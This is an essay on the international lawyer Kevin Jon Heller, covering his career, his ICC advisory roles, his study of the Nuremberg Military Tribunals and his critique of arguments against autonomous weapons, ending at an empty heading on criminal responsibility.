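# Kevin Jon Heller: from international criminal law to the debate over autonomous weapons

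## Education, academic posts and legal practice

Kevin Jon Heller is a scholar of international criminal law and Professor of International Law and Security at the University of Copenhagen. Heller wrote a history of the twelve American trials that followed the main Nuremberg trial, and has blogged for many years at Opinio Juris, a site about international law. Since 2022 Heller has also criticised the case against autonomous weapons, in particular what its supporters assume about the human soldiers the machines would replace.

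International criminal law is the law under which courts try individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to a war may fight, including whom and what they may attack. War crimes fall under both, because they are breaches of IHL serious enough for a court to punish the person who committed them. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

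### Education and early practice

Heller's first three degrees were not in law: a BA and an MA from the New School for Social Research in New York, and an MA in literature from Duke University. Biographies differ slightly on the subject of the New School degrees. *Professor Kevin Jon Heller (Academic Expert)*, a profile from Doughty Street Chambers, the London barristers' chambers of which Heller is an academic member, lists it as sociology. *Kevin Jon Heller*, a Salzburg Global conference biography from about 2010, lists it as social theory. Heller's 1996 article on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, "Power, Subjectification and Resistance in Foucault", published in the journal *SubStance*, reflects these interests before law.

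Heller then earned a JD, the American professional law degree, with distinction from Stanford. His doctorate came much later. Around 2010, he was already a senior lecturer in Melbourne and his Nuremberg book was due out the following March, but according to Salzburg Global he had yet to receive his PhD in law from Leiden University, which he expected in early 2011.

Heller clerked on the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and then spent four years as a criminal defence lawyer in Los Angeles. The cases included corporate manslaughter, racketeering, drug trafficking and securities fraud, according to Doughty Street Chambers. This was domestic criminal practice, and some of Heller's early scholarship stayed close to it. "The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence", published in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2006, starts from research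 on how jurors misjudge evidence. Heller's later writing on weapons also draws on psychological research into human error, applying it to soldiers.

### Academic posts

Heller taught at the University of Georgia and the University of Auckland before joining Melbourne Law School, where Heller was a senior lecturer in 2010 and later an associate professor and reader. In Melbourne, Heller also directed the international criminal law project at the Asia Pacific Centre for Military Law. The law school ran the centre jointly with the Australian Defence Force, which gave Heller a working connection to the military, as the Copenhagen chair did much later.

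After Melbourne, Heller became Professor of Criminal Law at SOAS, part of the University of London. According to a biography from about 2017 on Hybrid Justice, a website on courts that mix national and international elements, Heller held the SOAS chair and an associate professorship of public international law at the University of Amsterdam at the same time. By mid-2020, Heller's two posts were at Amsterdam and the Australian National University (ANU).

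Heller moved from his Amsterdam post to a new chair at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies on 1 August 2020. The centre's announcement that July also listed him as Professor of Law at the ANU (Centre for Military Studies, 2020), so he held the Danish and Australian chairs at the same time for a while. The centre is in the Department of Political Science, not the law faculty. The political parties behind Denmark's Defence Agreement, which sets the country's military spending, funded the chair. Their support included a grant to the centre and the Faculty of Law for work on the legal problems of taking part in military operations abroad, cyber operations and new military technologies. Autonomous weapons fit the last of these topics, though the announcement does not mention them.

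Heller continued to work on subjects other than weapons technology. In 2020 he was writing a book about the Vietnam War and international law with the Yale historian and lawyer Samuel Moyn. As of January 2026, Cambridge University Press was due to publish his own short book on the war and its environmental destruction later that year.

### Legal practice

Heller has practised in international cases while teaching. Heller was external legal adviser to Human Rights Watch, the New York advocacy group, on the trial of Saddam Hussein. For three years Heller was one of the formally appointed legal associates of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Heller also consulted for other defence teams there and at the tribunal for Rwanda, and later worked as a legal adviser and expert witness for the defence of Ramzi bin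 al-Shibh, one of the men on trial at Guantánamo Bay over the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Heller has also worked for victims and investigators. From 2016 to 2018 Heller was the plaintiffs' only expert witness in *Salim v Mitchell*, a successful suit against the psychologists who designed and administered the CIA's torture programme. The plaintiffs sued under the Alien Tort Statute, an American law that lets foreigners bring claims in US courts for certain violations of international law. According to Opinio Juris, Heller's evidence concerned medical experimentation. In 2020 the United Nations appointed Heller senior adviser on humanitarian and criminal law to UNITAD, its team investigating the crimes of Islamic State in Iraq. The job included designing training programmes for the Iraqi judges, prosecutors and investigators who would handle the trials. Heller has advised Britain's Serious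 Fraud Office on the corruption laws of eight African countries, and joined the advisory board of the Bar Human Rights Committee of England and Wales in 2019.

A third strand concerns the crime of aggression, roughly the waging of an unlawful war by a state's leaders. Heller took part in the International Criminal Court's negotiations over the crime and has since argued publicly about how to prosecute it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several proposals emerged for a special tribunal, because the court had no jurisdiction over the crime of aggression in that case. Heller thought the plan ill-advised. When Castro and Múgica Nano (2025) asked him about it again in *Entrevista a Kevin Jon Heller*, some forty governments had backed a tribunal created through the Council of Europe, and he gave a mixed answer.

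Heller said that a fully international tribunal would have been the better model on legal merits alone, since it could have set aside personal immunity, which shields a serving president or foreign minister from prosecution. But Heller had never believed that states would support one, and felt "somewhat vindicated" when they settled for a court that respects this immunity. Heller also conceded that critics who had found the earlier position too pessimistic may have had a point. Functional immunity, which protects officials for acts they perform on behalf of the state, is a harder question. Heller thinks it probably does not cover aggression. But states disagree, there have been almost no prosecutions since the Second World War from which to infer a rule, and a treaty among consenting states cannot change the law that applies to Russia. Heller was sure that the new tribunal would reject functional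 immunity, but much less sure that existing law allows it to.

### Special adviser at the International Criminal Court

Karim Khan, who became prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2021, appointed seventeen special advisers that September, including Heller, whose portfolio was called International Criminal Law Discourse (Centre for Military Studies, *Professor Kevin Jon Heller appointed Special Adviser to the ICC Prosecutor*, 2021). The ICC, in The Hague, is the permanent court for the four crimes of international criminal law. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, allows the prosecutor to appoint outside experts as advisers.

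In November 2023 Khan moved Heller to the post of Special Adviser on War Crimes, jointly with Tim McCormack, another law professor. Heller was the second person to hold the title, according to the University of Copenhagen's *CMS professor gets special role in war crimes investigations* (2023). The university counted the post among the most important at the court, although it is a part-time advisory role. Under the terms the ICC set out that month, special advisers advise the prosecutor within their own field and may help train staff. They work without pay and sign a confidentiality agreement. The prosecutor decides whether to seek charges.

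Heller told the University of Copenhagen that he and Khan had met almost fifteen years earlier as defence lawyers at the Yugoslavia tribunal. Khan had also led UNITAD while Heller was advising it.

Little of the work is public because of the confidentiality rule. With two other advisers, Heller wrote a long memorandum arguing that the Taliban had committed the crime against humanity of gender persecution by denying Afghan women and girls an education. The prosecutor's office later charged the Taliban's Supreme Leader and its Chief Justice with gender persecution. Heller also helped write the office's policy on environmental damage, identifying which war crimes and crimes against humanity can be committed by damaging the environment or can result in such damage.

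The third project, the investigation in Palestine, is the most contested. In 2024 it led to arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, the former defence minister Yoav Gallant and the Hamas leader Mohammed Deif. Heller helped prepare the applications, and described the process to the journalist Sondos Asem in February 2026. Investigators form a hypothesis about a suspect and a charge, test it against the evidence, and drop or replace whatever they do not expect to prove. The evidence in this case included witness testimony, satellite images and phone videos, which the office processed with machine learning. Late in the drafting, Khan brought in a panel of outside experts to look for weak points, which had never been done at the ICC.

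To issue a warrant, the judges need only find reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. Khan's stricter policy required a reasonable prospect of conviction. Heller told Asem, in *Will Israel and Trump force the ICC to drop the Netanyahu arrest warrant?*, that the judges had accepted perhaps 90 to 95 per cent of the charges, refusing those of extermination and a couple concerning attacks on civilians. This is an insider's account of a success, and the applications are secret, so outsiders cannot check how strong the evidence was.

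Heller gave that interview as an academic, not on behalf of the prosecutor's office. Heller's published arguments on autonomous weapons are likewise not positions of the court, though the ICC title is evidence of Heller's standing in the law of war crimes.

### Positions in late 2026

Published profiles differ on Heller's current positions, mostly because institutions leave old biographies online. Heller clearly holds the Copenhagen chair, which is listed first in the biography in the Stockholm Centre for International Law and Justice's *The Role of a Special Adviser to the Prosecutor* (2026), a seminar notice of 16 January. The notice also lists Heller as editor-in-chief of Opinio Juris and an academic member of Doughty Street Chambers.

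Heller's ANU post has almost certainly ended. The ICC's *Special Adviser on War Crimes*, a short biography in a file from May 2024, lists the post as current, and other sites have reused its wording. But Doughty Street Chambers lists the ANU among his former employers. Its profile is undated but describes the prosecutor's environmental policy as forthcoming, and the office had launched that policy by January 2026, so Heller had probably left the ANU by the end of 2025. The Stockholm notice does not mention the ANU either.

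In August 2025 the law journal of Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires introduced Heller as the university's Distinguished Visiting Professor of Law, and Doughty Street lists the post as current. The Stockholm biography does not mention it, so he may no longer hold it, but the biography may have left it out only for brevity.

Heller's ICC role is the hardest to confirm. Heller was on the court's list of advisers in November 2025 and still had the title of Special Adviser on War Crimes to the prosecutor in February 2026. Khan had been on leave since May 2025 while United Nations investigators examined allegations of sexual misconduct. The governing body of the court's member states suspended Khan on 8 June 2026, according to UN News (2026). Laucci (2026) recounts that on 24 July, 82 member states found that Khan had committed serious misconduct, and the vote ended Khan's term. The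 two deputy prosecutors continued to run the office, and at the start of September there was still no timetable for electing a successor. It is unclear whether the advisers Khan chose have kept their posts, so February 2026 is the last date for which Heller's title can be confirmed.

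## The book on the Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the writing at Opinio Juris

Heller's main scholarly work is *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law*, which Oxford University Press published in 2011. The tribunals were American courts that held twelve trials of 177 people between December 1946 and April 1949. They sat in the same Palace of Justice as the earlier and better-known International Military Tribunal, where American, British, French and Soviet judges tried Göring, Hess, Speer and other Nazi leaders.

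### The twelve trials

The four powers occupying Germany had agreed on a common statute, Control Council Law No. 10, which covered crimes against peace (the older name for aggression), war crimes, crimes against humanity, and membership in a criminal organisation. The Allies then left prosecutions to each power in its own zone instead of holding a second joint trial. In the American zone, Ordinance No. 7 set the procedure. American judges heard the cases, and Brigadier General Telford Taylor led the prosecution. Defendants could not appeal, but the American military governor could reduce their sentences.

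The defendants included doctors who had experimented on prisoners, judges, generals, diplomats, commanders of mobile killing squads, and the industrialists of Flick, Krupp and IG Farben. The tribunals convicted 142 of them and sentenced 25 to death. Taylor had expected at least 36 trials. The prosecutors had identified some 2,500 major suspects, and about 7 per cent of them stood trial.

Heller argues in the book's *Introduction* (2011) that these trials matter more to lawyers than the more famous International Military Tribunal. That tribunal established that individuals can commit crimes under international law, but its judges wrote almost nothing about evidence, defences, sentencing or the different ways of taking part in a crime. The later tribunals covered all of these in 3,828 pages of judgments. They also dealt with the Holocaust far more fully, and Taylor's office included crimes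 against Jews in all twelve indictments. At the first trial, Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, cared most about proving that aggressive war was criminal, and the judges gave the murder of the Jews twelve paragraphs.

### How Heller came to write the book

Heller found the subject when Roger Clark, who was helping to draft the ICC's definition of aggression, asked for a report on how the Nuremberg-era courts had decided who counted as a leader. Heller was shocked to find almost no serious legal scholarship on the twelve trials, as he recalled in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law* (2011), a post at Opinio Juris. The only two general studies were a short account by Taylor from 1949 and a 1959 attack on the trials' fairness by August von Knieriem, IG Farben's former chief lawyer, whom Taylor's office had prosecuted without success.

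The official record ran to 132,855 pages of transcripts, with more than 1,300 witnesses and 30,000 documents. Heller also spent months in archives, especially with Taylor's papers at Columbia Law School, and found hundreds of documents that legal scholars had never discussed. Some concerned suspects whom Taylor had decided not to charge. Letters showed that the Americans had set out to establish genocide as a crime against humanity, although Law No. 10 did not mention genocide.

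The book has sixteen chapters in five parts. The first part covers the origins of the trials, and the second covers their legal basis, evidence and procedure. The third discusses each crime in turn, the fourth covers modes of participation and defences, and the fifth covers the sentences, the early releases and the trials' influence on later law.

The book and Heller's Leiden doctorate are essentially the same work. The thesis, dated 16 June 2011, has the same title and sixteen chapters as the book. Bonnevalle-Kok's *Recensie van dissertatie* (2013) reviews the Oxford edition as a dissertation.

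### A banker's acquittal

A dispute about accomplices shows how Heller works. In 2009 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided *Presbyterian Church of Sudan v Talisman Energy*, a suit against an oil company under the Alien Tort Statute. The judges had to decide whether an accomplice must want the crime to happen or need only know that their help will contribute to it. They required purpose, on the ground that this had been the law at Nuremberg. Purpose is much harder to prove against a company than knowledge, because a company may know about atrocities and profit from them without wanting them to happen.

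The court's only authority for this was the acquittal of Karl Rasche, head of the Dresdner Bank, who had lent money to SS businesses that used slave labour. Rasche was tried in the Ministries case, alongside senior officials from the Berlin ministries.

Heller checked the other judgments to see whether Rasche's case was typical. In the thesis version of *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law* (2011), he shows that the tribunals asked whether a defendant had taken part in a criminal enterprise, such as the concentration camp system, rather than treating aiding a crime as a separate category. The prosecution had to prove that the enterprise existed, that someone committed a crime in pursuit of it, and that the defendant knew about the enterprise and participated in it. It did not have to prove that the defendant wanted the crimes.

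The tribunal that acquitted Rasche had applied this test to others. It convicted Emil Puhl, vice-president of the Reichsbank, of taking part in the extermination programme because he had helped dispose of property taken from concentration camp inmates. The judges thought he had probably found the work repugnant, but he had known where the property came from. They also held two Foreign Office officials responsible for the deportation of Jews, while accepting that neither man had privately approved of it.

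Anyone who helped to create a criminal enterprise was responsible for it, but someone who merely carried it out was responsible only if they had real authority and discretion. The finance minister, Schwerin von Krosigk, had funded the camps, yet the judges did not hold him responsible because Hitler had ordered the payments and the minister had no say over the money.

By these standards, the tribunal should have convicted Rasche. The judges believed he knew about the slave labour and had authority and discretion over the loans. But they acquitted him, reasoning that a bank sells credit as a merchant sells any other commodity and does not become the borrower's partner. Heller calls this leniency unprincipled and compares it with other cases in which the tribunals were lenient towards bankers and industrialists. On this reading, the Second Circuit mistook an exceptional acquittal for the tribunals'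 general rule.

Heller is persuasive about the general rule, but less so about Rasche. The Introduction describes Rasche as the only defendant whom the judges held to a standard of purpose. But in the passage Heller quotes from the judgment, the judges ask whether making a loan is a crime at all, and do not discuss purpose. If that was the real ground, *Talisman* was even more mistaken, but companies gain a different defence, that ordinary commerce is not participation.

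An American trial court had already drawn a similar lesson from Rasche's acquittal in litigation over South African apartheid. It held that supplying interchangeable resources such as money or building materials could not count as substantial assistance. Heller responds by citing the conviction of the SS official Tschentscher, whom the judges held responsible for his part in the camp system because he had allocated food and clothing to the camps. Heller also speculates that the Second Circuit might have decided *Talisman* differently if the book had existed in time.

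Heller prefers the tribunals' approach to its modern counterpart, joint criminal enterprise, which the Yugoslavia tribunal used to convict people who took part in a common criminal plan. The modern doctrine requires intent, but almost any contribution is enough, and it does not distinguish the people who designed a plan from those who merely helped carry it out. The Nuremberg judges made that distinction, and Heller thinks this matches punishment to guilt better.

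### The crimes

Heller finds the tribunals' treatment of the crimes mostly progressive, with some bad lapses. The judges extended the law of aggression to invasions that met no resistance, such as those of Austria and Czechoslovakia, and modern law has followed them. But Heller thinks two of the resulting convictions almost certainly punished men for something that was not yet a crime. His research had started with the question of who counts as a leader. The tribunals included anyone able to shape or influence a state's policy, including private industrialists, while the ICC's definition covers only those who can control or direct the state's action. The ICC's drafters said they were following Nuremberg, but Heller shows that they narrowed the standard.

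The lapses were mainly in the law of war. The judges in the Hostage case, a trial of generals who had served in the Balkans, accepted that existing law sometimes allowed an army to execute innocent civilians in reprisal, and they called for a treaty to change this. The Fourth Geneva Convention banned hostage-taking and reprisals against civilians in 1949, probably in response to the judgment.

The same judges held that a court must acquit a commander who honestly believed his actions were militarily necessary, however unreasonable the belief. Heller traces this idea into the ICC's rules on proportionality. IHL prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, but under the ICC's rules a court must acquit a commander who honestly thought the harm was not clearly excessive. Heller would rather ask what a reasonable commander would have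 thought, because he thinks the honest-belief test gives civilians too little protection.

Modern courts hold that crimes against humanity need no connection to a war, and they cite two of the Nuremberg judgments in support. Heller calls this rule progressive, but he points out that the judges in those two cases mentioned the issue only in passing, while two other tribunals had to decide it and did require a connection. He concludes that how far Nuremberg supports the modern rule is an open question.

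Heller is harsher about how the Yugoslavia tribunal treated a second requirement. The tribunal held that an attack on civilians need only be widespread or systematic, although the Nuremberg judges had consistently required both. It cited no earlier authority that supported this, and Heller suspects that its judges wanted to make the crime as easy as possible to prosecute.

### Sentences and early releases

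Heller concludes that the trials were fair by the standards of international courts, even though prosecutors relied heavily on statements defendants made without a lawyer. The tribunals acquitted 35 people, or 20 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at the first Nuremberg trial. Heller found no obvious case of an innocent person being convicted, but he did find that guilty people were acquitted. They included twelve industrialists cleared of slave-labour charges because the judges accepted that they had acted out of necessity. Sentences were fairly consistent, but many were light. Alfried Krupp, for example, received twelve years after working thousands of slaves to death in his factories.

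Heller's *Conclusion* (2011) calls what came next a "complete failure". John McCloy, the American High Commissioner for Germany, set up a clemency board in 1950. The board heard fifty defence lawyers but no prosecutors, and in nearly every case it read only the judgment, not the evidence. In January 1951 McCloy reduced the sentences of 77 of the 89 prisoners who had applied, and spared ten of the fifteen facing execution. The historian Robert Hutchinson gives the same figures in a later book, quoted in Get History's *Robert Hutchinson, After Nuremberg*. The last prisoner was released in 1958, and no one sentenced to life had served more than ten years.

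Heller blames the Cold War. The United States wanted West Germany as an ally, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's rearmament advisers warned McCloy's staff that Germany would not be an armed ally if the prisoners were hanged. The National WWII Museum argues instead, in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and "American Justice"*, that the officials had wrongly come to believe the verdicts were unjust and were not putting politics above law.

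Heller's own chapter on the releases contains evidence for both views. The board repeatedly found that guilt had not been proved, although McCloy had told it not to reopen such questions. McCloy also let five executions go ahead despite the German warnings, so political pressure did not decide everything. But he spared more of the fifteen than the seven his board had recommended, and between its report and his decision the Korean War had made German rearmament urgent. He had also privately believed from early on that better relations with Germany required some solution to the problem of the prisoners. Mistaken doubts about the verdicts probably explain much of the board's advice, while politics better explains why McCloy wanted a board and why he was more generous than its members.

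The Cold War also damaged Taylor's hope of teaching ordinary Germans about Nazi crimes. In October 1949 the US Army cancelled plans to publish the trial records in German. The share of Germans who thought National Socialism was a good idea badly carried out had risen from 40 per cent in 1946 to 55.5 per cent in 1948. Heller accepts that nobody can isolate the effect of the trials on these figures.

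### How much weight the judgments carry

Later judges have disagreed about what kind of court the tribunals were. In the *Erdemović* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal had to decide whether a soldier who took part in a mass execution could plead duress, meaning that he had acted under threat. One of the Nuremberg tribunals had accepted such a plea. Two judges in the majority gave that ruling no special weight because they thought the tribunals had applied American law. Antonio Cassese, dissenting, thought the tribunals' judgments deserved more respect than those of national courts because Law No. 10 was an agreement among four powers.

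Heller agrees with Cassese about the tribunals' rulings on crimes and modes of participation. He regards the tribunals as inter-Allied courts, neither fully international nor simply American, which applied what they took to be international law. He disagrees with Cassese about defences. The Nuremberg judges drew on the domestic law of various countries when they ruled on defences, so in his view their rulings on duress deserve no more weight than a national court's. Heller thus rejects the majority's reasoning, but he also rejects Cassese's reliance on those rulings as precedent in his dissent.

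### Reviews and edited books

Reviewers mostly praised *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law*. O'Leary (2013), writing for the London School of Economics, found it rich in detail and a valuable starting point for further research. Sara Kendall, in the *Melbourne Journal of International Law*, called it the most extensive and authoritative text on the tribunals to date. Kendall's comment is quoted here from the bookseller Abbey's listing, which reproduces only praise.

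The Claremont Review of Books was more sceptical. Its reviewer discussed the book alongside a polemic against the ICC, and objected that international criminal law is "quite new and not at all well-established", despite the title's reference to its origins. This criticism is aimed at the field more than at Heller's research. Many modern courts have relied on the tribunals, which partly answers it. But Heller also shows that those courts often misread the judgments or cited only the convenient ones, which gives the sceptical view some support.

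Heller has also co-edited *The Handbook of Comparative Criminal Law* (2010), *The Hidden Histories of War Crimes Trials* (2013), *The Oxford Handbook of International Criminal Law* (2018) and *Contingency in International Law* (2021). The last is about whether international law could have developed differently.

### Opinio Juris

Heller has written at Opinio Juris for most of his academic career. According to his ICC biography from May 2024, it is the oldest blog devoted to the scholarly discussion of international law. He had been a member for more than fifteen years by then, according to the same biography, so he must have joined by spring 2009, well before becoming editor-in-chief.

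In the Nuremberg book, Heller describes what *Talisman* did to lawsuits against companies with the phrase "death knell", which he borrows from a post that Roger Alford published on Opinio Juris in October 2009, soon after the ruling. Two years later Opinio Juris (2011) opened a joint discussion of the finished book with EJIL: Talk!, another international law blog. The commentators included Michael Marrus of Toronto. In the book, Heller discusses Marrus's view that the doctors' trial ended in many acquittals because the prosecutors had moved too quickly on too little evidence.

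Heller's opening post is more informal than the book. He explained that he had written the book because "I wanted to read it" and that he found it hard to reduce to a single thesis. He doubted that he would ever be skilled enough to count as a professional historian, but he did not soften the book's main historical claim, that Cold War pressure had often distorted the tribunals' law.

One reply at Opinio Juris, *Kevin Jon Heller and the Historical Legacy* (2011), discussed the irony that the trials had fallen into obscurity, although Taylor had expected many books about them and they covered more law than the first trial and judged seven times as many defendants. In another reply there, *International Politics and the Nuremberg Military Trials* (2011), a historian wrote that Heller's judgments were always judicious, even if some scholars might quibble with particular points.

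## How Heller came to autonomous weapons, and the argument from law

Heller began publishing on autonomous weapons in 2022, after working mostly on criminal trials and the law of war. His main article on the weapons does not explain what drew him to them, so the account below is an inference from his works. Two of them, from 2006 and 2013, seem to have prepared him for the subject, although neither is about autonomous weapons.

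In *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence*, Heller (2006) asked why jurors trust eyewitnesses and confessions more than DNA and fingerprints, which are normally more reliable. He argued that jurors do not calculate probabilities at all. They try to imagine a story in which the defendant is innocent, which is usually easier when the evidence is circumstantial. The usual explanation, that jurors misjudge the probabilities, did not fit research showing that they often acquit in circumstantial cases even when they know that guilt is probable enough to convict. Announcing the article at Opinio Juris (2006), Heller conceded that it was not about international law. He describes the same mechanism in his later work on weapons, without citing the 2006 article, when he argues that a soldier new to urban combat overrates the chance of an ambush because an ambush is easy to imagine.

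Heller's 2013 article, *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, is closer to the subject. It examined American "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorism but whose identities the attackers do not know. Most American drone attacks were of this kind, yet scholars had hardly considered whether they were legal. The abstract, which Heller posted on Opinio Juris (2012), cites a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010 were senior figures. According to a UCLA lecture notice (2013), he concluded that the United States appeared to have relied on some signatures that were unlawful in themselves, and on others that were lawful only if interpreted in a way its practice did not suggest. He also doubted that it demanded enough evidence to overcome the presumption that a person is a civilian. The debate about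 autonomous weapons also centres on when an attacker may lawfully kill someone based on outward signs alone.

Heller moved to Copenhagen in 2020. In 2022, Heller and the researcher Lena Trabucco published "Beyond the Ban", which compares how well machines and soldiers can comply with IHL. Heller made the full argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, published in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2023. The article's conclusion opens with a passage on military necessity from the Hostage case, one of the judgments Heller had studied for the Nuremberg book.

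In May 2025 the journal published an online symposium on the article. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, replied with *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. The other reply was by Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London, and Neil Renic, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales and a fellow of Heller's centre. Heller answered both in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

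### Objections of principle

Heller criticizes the case for banning autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2013, wants a treaty against autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over the use of force. States disagree about what such control requires. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had given an expert group in Geneva until their review conference in late 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. The group works by consensus, and its mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding.

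Heller discusses four deontological objections to autonomous weapons, which would hold even if the weapons produced better outcomes than soldiers. One is that only a being with morality may decide to kill. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of that decision, however accurate it is. Heller replies that the machine carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so when it kills, a human, not the machine, has decided to kill.

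The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raises a more careful version of this worry. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which armoured vehicle it will hit, or where or when, and so arguably does not apply their intent to each attack. Heller answers that armed forces have fought this way for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine used acoustic signatures to attack any Soviet submarine that came close enough. On land, soldiers fire at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself, or fill an area with fire without aiming at anyone in particular.

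Other critics hold that whoever kills must be able to suffer for it, or must risk their own life. Heller doubts that soldiers in a firefight think about much beyond survival, and notes that the people who program or activate a machine can also feel the burden of killing. As for risk, the whole purpose of cruise missiles, drones and high-altitude bombing is to protect one's own side. Heller thinks it unethical to send soldiers to avoidable deaths for a chivalric ideal.

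The last of the four objections is that a machine violates human dignity by reducing its victim to a data point. Heller replies that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows no more about the people below than a machine would, and that most drone victims died in signature strikes, which target people for their patterns of behavior without knowing who they are. Victims of long-range fire cannot tell whether a human or a machine launched the missile. Some might even prefer the machine, because it kills without hatred and, if it is as accurate as Heller expects, more quickly.

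Heller answers each objection in much the same way. He argues that an objection that also condemns torpedoes, artillery and high-altitude bombing is an objection to modern war, not to autonomous weapons. This shows that many critics are inconsistent, but not that their objections are wrong, since a pacifist could accept every comparison and still hold them. Signature strikes are also an awkward precedent for Heller, who had found some of them unlawful.

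Schwarz and Renic deny that the older weapons are comparable, because the systems that worry critics would use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics than a torpedo needs. The naval examples are weak support for using such systems among civilians, since there are few civilians that an anti-submarine torpedo could hit by mistake. Schwarz and Renic also argue that a soldier who fires on a suspected position at least understands what it means to kill a person. Heller can answer that the officer who activates a machine understands this too. The remaining dispute is whether that understanding has to be present at the moment of the attack.

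Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who would reject these weapons even if they saved lives, because one either accepts that premise or does not. But he thinks most people would not go that far. He cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of the weapons, who grants that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using them.

### Surrender and the nature of IHL

Most critics therefore make consequentialist objections, based on the harm they expect autonomous weapons to cause. Heller assesses these objections by comparing the weapons with human soldiers. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers can. If the weapon would spare more civilians, Heller thinks the law would even oblige the state to use it. He bases this on the First Additional Protocol,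 a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, which requires constant care to spare civilians.

The IHL rule of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives but not on civilians. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot apply this rule, because telling a fighter from a civilian often requires judging a person's intentions. Heller replies that the law mostly relies on what an attacker can see. Someone in enemy uniform is a lawful target even when asleep, so the attacker only has to recognise the uniform.

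Surrender is a harder case, and Heller discusses it at length. Article 41 of the Protocol prohibits attacks on a person who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, which includes anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". According to the ICRC's commentary, soldiers do this by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, or by coming out of shelter with a white flag. Aircrew waggle their aircraft's wings while opening the cockpit, and ships cease fire and lower their flag. A soldier who wants to give up but has not shown it is still a lawful target. Once he has raised his hands, he is protected until he does something hostile, such as picking up his rifle, even if the enemy suspects a trick. Heller concludes that recognising surrender means recognising a limited number of visible acts, much like recognising a uniform.

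Sparrow disagrees because the signs of surrender vary between countries and between types of unit, and the two sides may not share the same conventions. He therefore thinks recognising surrender is fundamentally about recognising an intention. A machine would also have to detect false surrenders. Heller responds that humans are bad at this too, or combatants would have stopped using the trick long ago. A machine could notice a hand moving towards a weapon, and because it has no fear of dying, it could wait longer before firing. But he admits there is no obvious way to compare how well humans and machines detect such tricks.

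Heller is right about the legal test, since Article 41 protects people for what they express, not what they privately want. But this does not fully answer Sparrow's point that signs of surrender vary. The commentary describes what soldiers do "in general" and gives other ways of surrendering as examples, so its list does not seem complete. A frightened conscript may improvise a sign of surrender that another person would understand but no programmer anticipated. Bo adds that many states still find it difficult to train systems to recognise people who are surrendering or wounded.

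Schwarz and Renic object to treating compliance as a recognition task at all. They argue that IHL developed around human agents and presupposes their judgement, including their capacity for error. They also argue that it matters who kills, because a machine cannot understand human situations, respond to vulnerability or grasp the value of a life. They do not claim that soldiers are even mostly good. In their view, reducing distinction to object recognition separates the letter of the law from its spirit and favours the machine from the start.

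Heller replies that this logic was already in IHL, which distinguishes combatants from civilians, military objectives from civilian objects, and people who are fighting from people who are surrendering, generally by visible behaviour. He calls this the law's "machine logic" and thinks ordinary soldiers can comply only because the rules are so simple. He also says his critics never explain why killing by machines would make war more violent.

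Heller's argument about distinction is the stronger one, at least for the central cases. He accepts that distinction sometimes depends on other people's intentions, especially when it is unclear whether a civilian has joined the fighting. But his question about violence is only a partial reply to the claim that it matters who kills. Schwarz and Renic predict that autonomous weapons will make war less humane, and Heller can fairly ask for evidence of that. They also hold that killing without understanding is wrong in itself, which evidence about casualties cannot settle.

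### Proportionality and compassion

Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so it does not fit Heller's account of simple binary decisions. Heller concedes that machines will struggle with this, particularly with valuing the advantage. There is no common unit for comparing, say, the loss of vital civilian infrastructure with the destruction of one tank and its crew of four.

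Heller doubts that humans judge proportionality any better, and argues that autonomous weapons can avoid much of the problem. States could use them against incoming missiles or submarines, where few civilians are present, or against a target so valuable that only massive civilian harm would be excessive. Greater accuracy would also reduce the civilian harm that has to be weighed. Heller even says that a tiny drone that kills with three grams of explosive will always be proportionate if its operators direct it at military objectives, because the expected civilian harm is zero, but this is true only if the drone identifies the right person.

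Some critics argue that soldiers must be human because only humans feel compassion. Heller answers that IHL never requires a soldier to spare an enemy who is a lawful target, and that mercy can lead to deaths later. He takes an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer. At Anzio, in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in plain view and frightened him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was angry because the German could now report where their trenches were.

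Heller finds the sergeant's view at least as reasonable as Walzer's praise for the soldiers. The stronger form of the compassion argument is that a soldier can refuse an unlawful order to kill civilians. Heller suggests that programmers could build in a rule against attacking anyone the machine identifies as a civilian, and that commanders could not override this rule. But the government that gives the unlawful order may also control the programming.

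### Criminal responsibility

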